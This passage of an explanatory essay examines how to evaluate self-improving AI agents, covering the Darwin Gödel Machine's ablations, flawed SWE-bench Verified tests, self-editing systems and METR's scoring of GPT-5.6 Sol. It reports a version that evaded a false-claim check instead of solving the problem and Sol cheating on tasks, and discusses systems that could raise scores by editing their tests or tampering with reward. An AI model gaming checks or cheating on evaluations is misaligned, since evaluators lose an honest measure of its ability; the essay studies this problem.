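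The Polyglot scores came from only 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent's score hardly changed, but the best agent's fell by 7 points, as one would expect if its original score was partly luck. About two-thirds of the gain remained on the full benchmark, so luck can't explain all of it. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest versions were tested on 200 tasks, where chance typically moves a score by 3 or 4 points, much less than the 30-point gain.

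#### Where the gain came from

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed:

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

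In the fourth row, the agents get better at coding, but the agent that modifies them does not improve. This setup still gains 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching through many possible changes, and roughly 11 points came from letting improved agents make the next changes. The archive mattered even more, since without it the system gained 3 points on one benchmark and none on the other.

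Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself. Their results give this some support. In the full system, 51.3% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes. They also ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the reduced systems is unlikely to be noise.

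They then checked whether the improvements depended on the model or the benchmark. The results vary a lot:

| Best agent from | Tested with | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
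| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of o3-mini | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of o3-mini | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are general. This seems right for the agent developed on SWE-bench Verified, which did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The conclusion is much less convincing for the Polyglot agent, whose changes raised its score by only about one point with either Claude model. Those changes may have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models don't have.

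In a side study on reducing a model's false claims, one version raised its score by evading the check instead of solving the problem.

#### What the system couldn't change

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite any part of the agent's code, including the tools it uses to rewrite code. But the language model is frozen, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive are fixed, as are the benchmark, the time limits and the isolated environment. So the system redesigns the code around the model, much as people did with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model and changing the archive's rules to future work. They also suggest keeping one part unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest.

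An evaluator can compare the agent after round 80 with the first agent because both faced the same fixed tasks and scoring rules. The evaluator still has to say whether they are judging the best version in the archive or the archive as a whole, because the 50.0% is only the best version's score. A customer would use only that version, but the process that produced it needed many of the others.

### When the benchmark turns out to be flawed

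A fixed benchmark can still measure ability poorly. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

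The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit implies that about 82 of its 500 problems, or 16%, have faulty tests. A system that uses the benchmark as its acceptance test would sometimes reject a version for solving a problem correctly. If it ran for long enough, it might also come to favour versions that guess what the faulty tests expect.

Memorization of training data casts less doubt on the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement than on its final score. The first and best agents used the same model, so both had access to whatever it had memorized. Some of the changes may have helped the agent use that material better, but it also doubled its score on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues consider less likely to be in the training data. An evaluator can be fairly confident that the final agent was better than the first, but less confident that it could solve half of all problems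 of this kind.

### Systems that edit how they improve

*Hyperagents*, a 2026 system, and the earlier Gödel Agent go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because they can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The paper credits them with gains in several domains.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to programs such as Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which in the early 1980s generated, tested and rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who in practice served as the acceptance test by interpreting the results and removing rules that led nowhere.

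| System | What it can rewrite | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its rules for solving problems | The user's judgement of the results |
| ADAS, a 2025 system for designing agents | The agents it designs | The agent that does the designing, and the benchmark |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, including its editing tools | The language model, the archive's rules and the benchmark |
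| Hyperagents and Gödel Agent | Also the procedure for modifying themselves | The tasks and scores that show whether they have improved |

The last row is partly a matter of logic. A system can edit its method of improvement without editing the measure of improvement. If it could edit both, it could raise its score by making the test easier. The score would then no longer measure ability, like the chess player's score after it replaced its utility function.

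An evaluator can also postpone part of the decision until after the change. Ren and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's *success-story algorithm* from the 1990s, which undoes self-modifications that aren't followed by a lasting acceleration in reward. This would catch some losses that a short exam misses, but it works only if the system can't tamper with the reward and someone can undo the changes. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the software around a model are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model. A lenient test is therefore more reasonable for a new editing tool than for a retrained model, especially if the old weights are gone.

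### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator may not be able to settle on a score if the model cheats, even when the model and tasks are fixed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person.

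Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how evaluators score its cheating. The choice of scoring alone changes the result by a factor of at least 23.

When a model cheats on a task, there is more than one reasonable way to score the run. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out avoids both problems, but could distort the result if models cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest.

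Suppose a company has a model with a time horizon of 20 hours and would replace it with any successor that has a longer one. It would reject Sol based on the lowest figure and accept it based on either of the others. A larger sample of tasks wouldn't resolve this, because the company would still have to decide what to do about the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.
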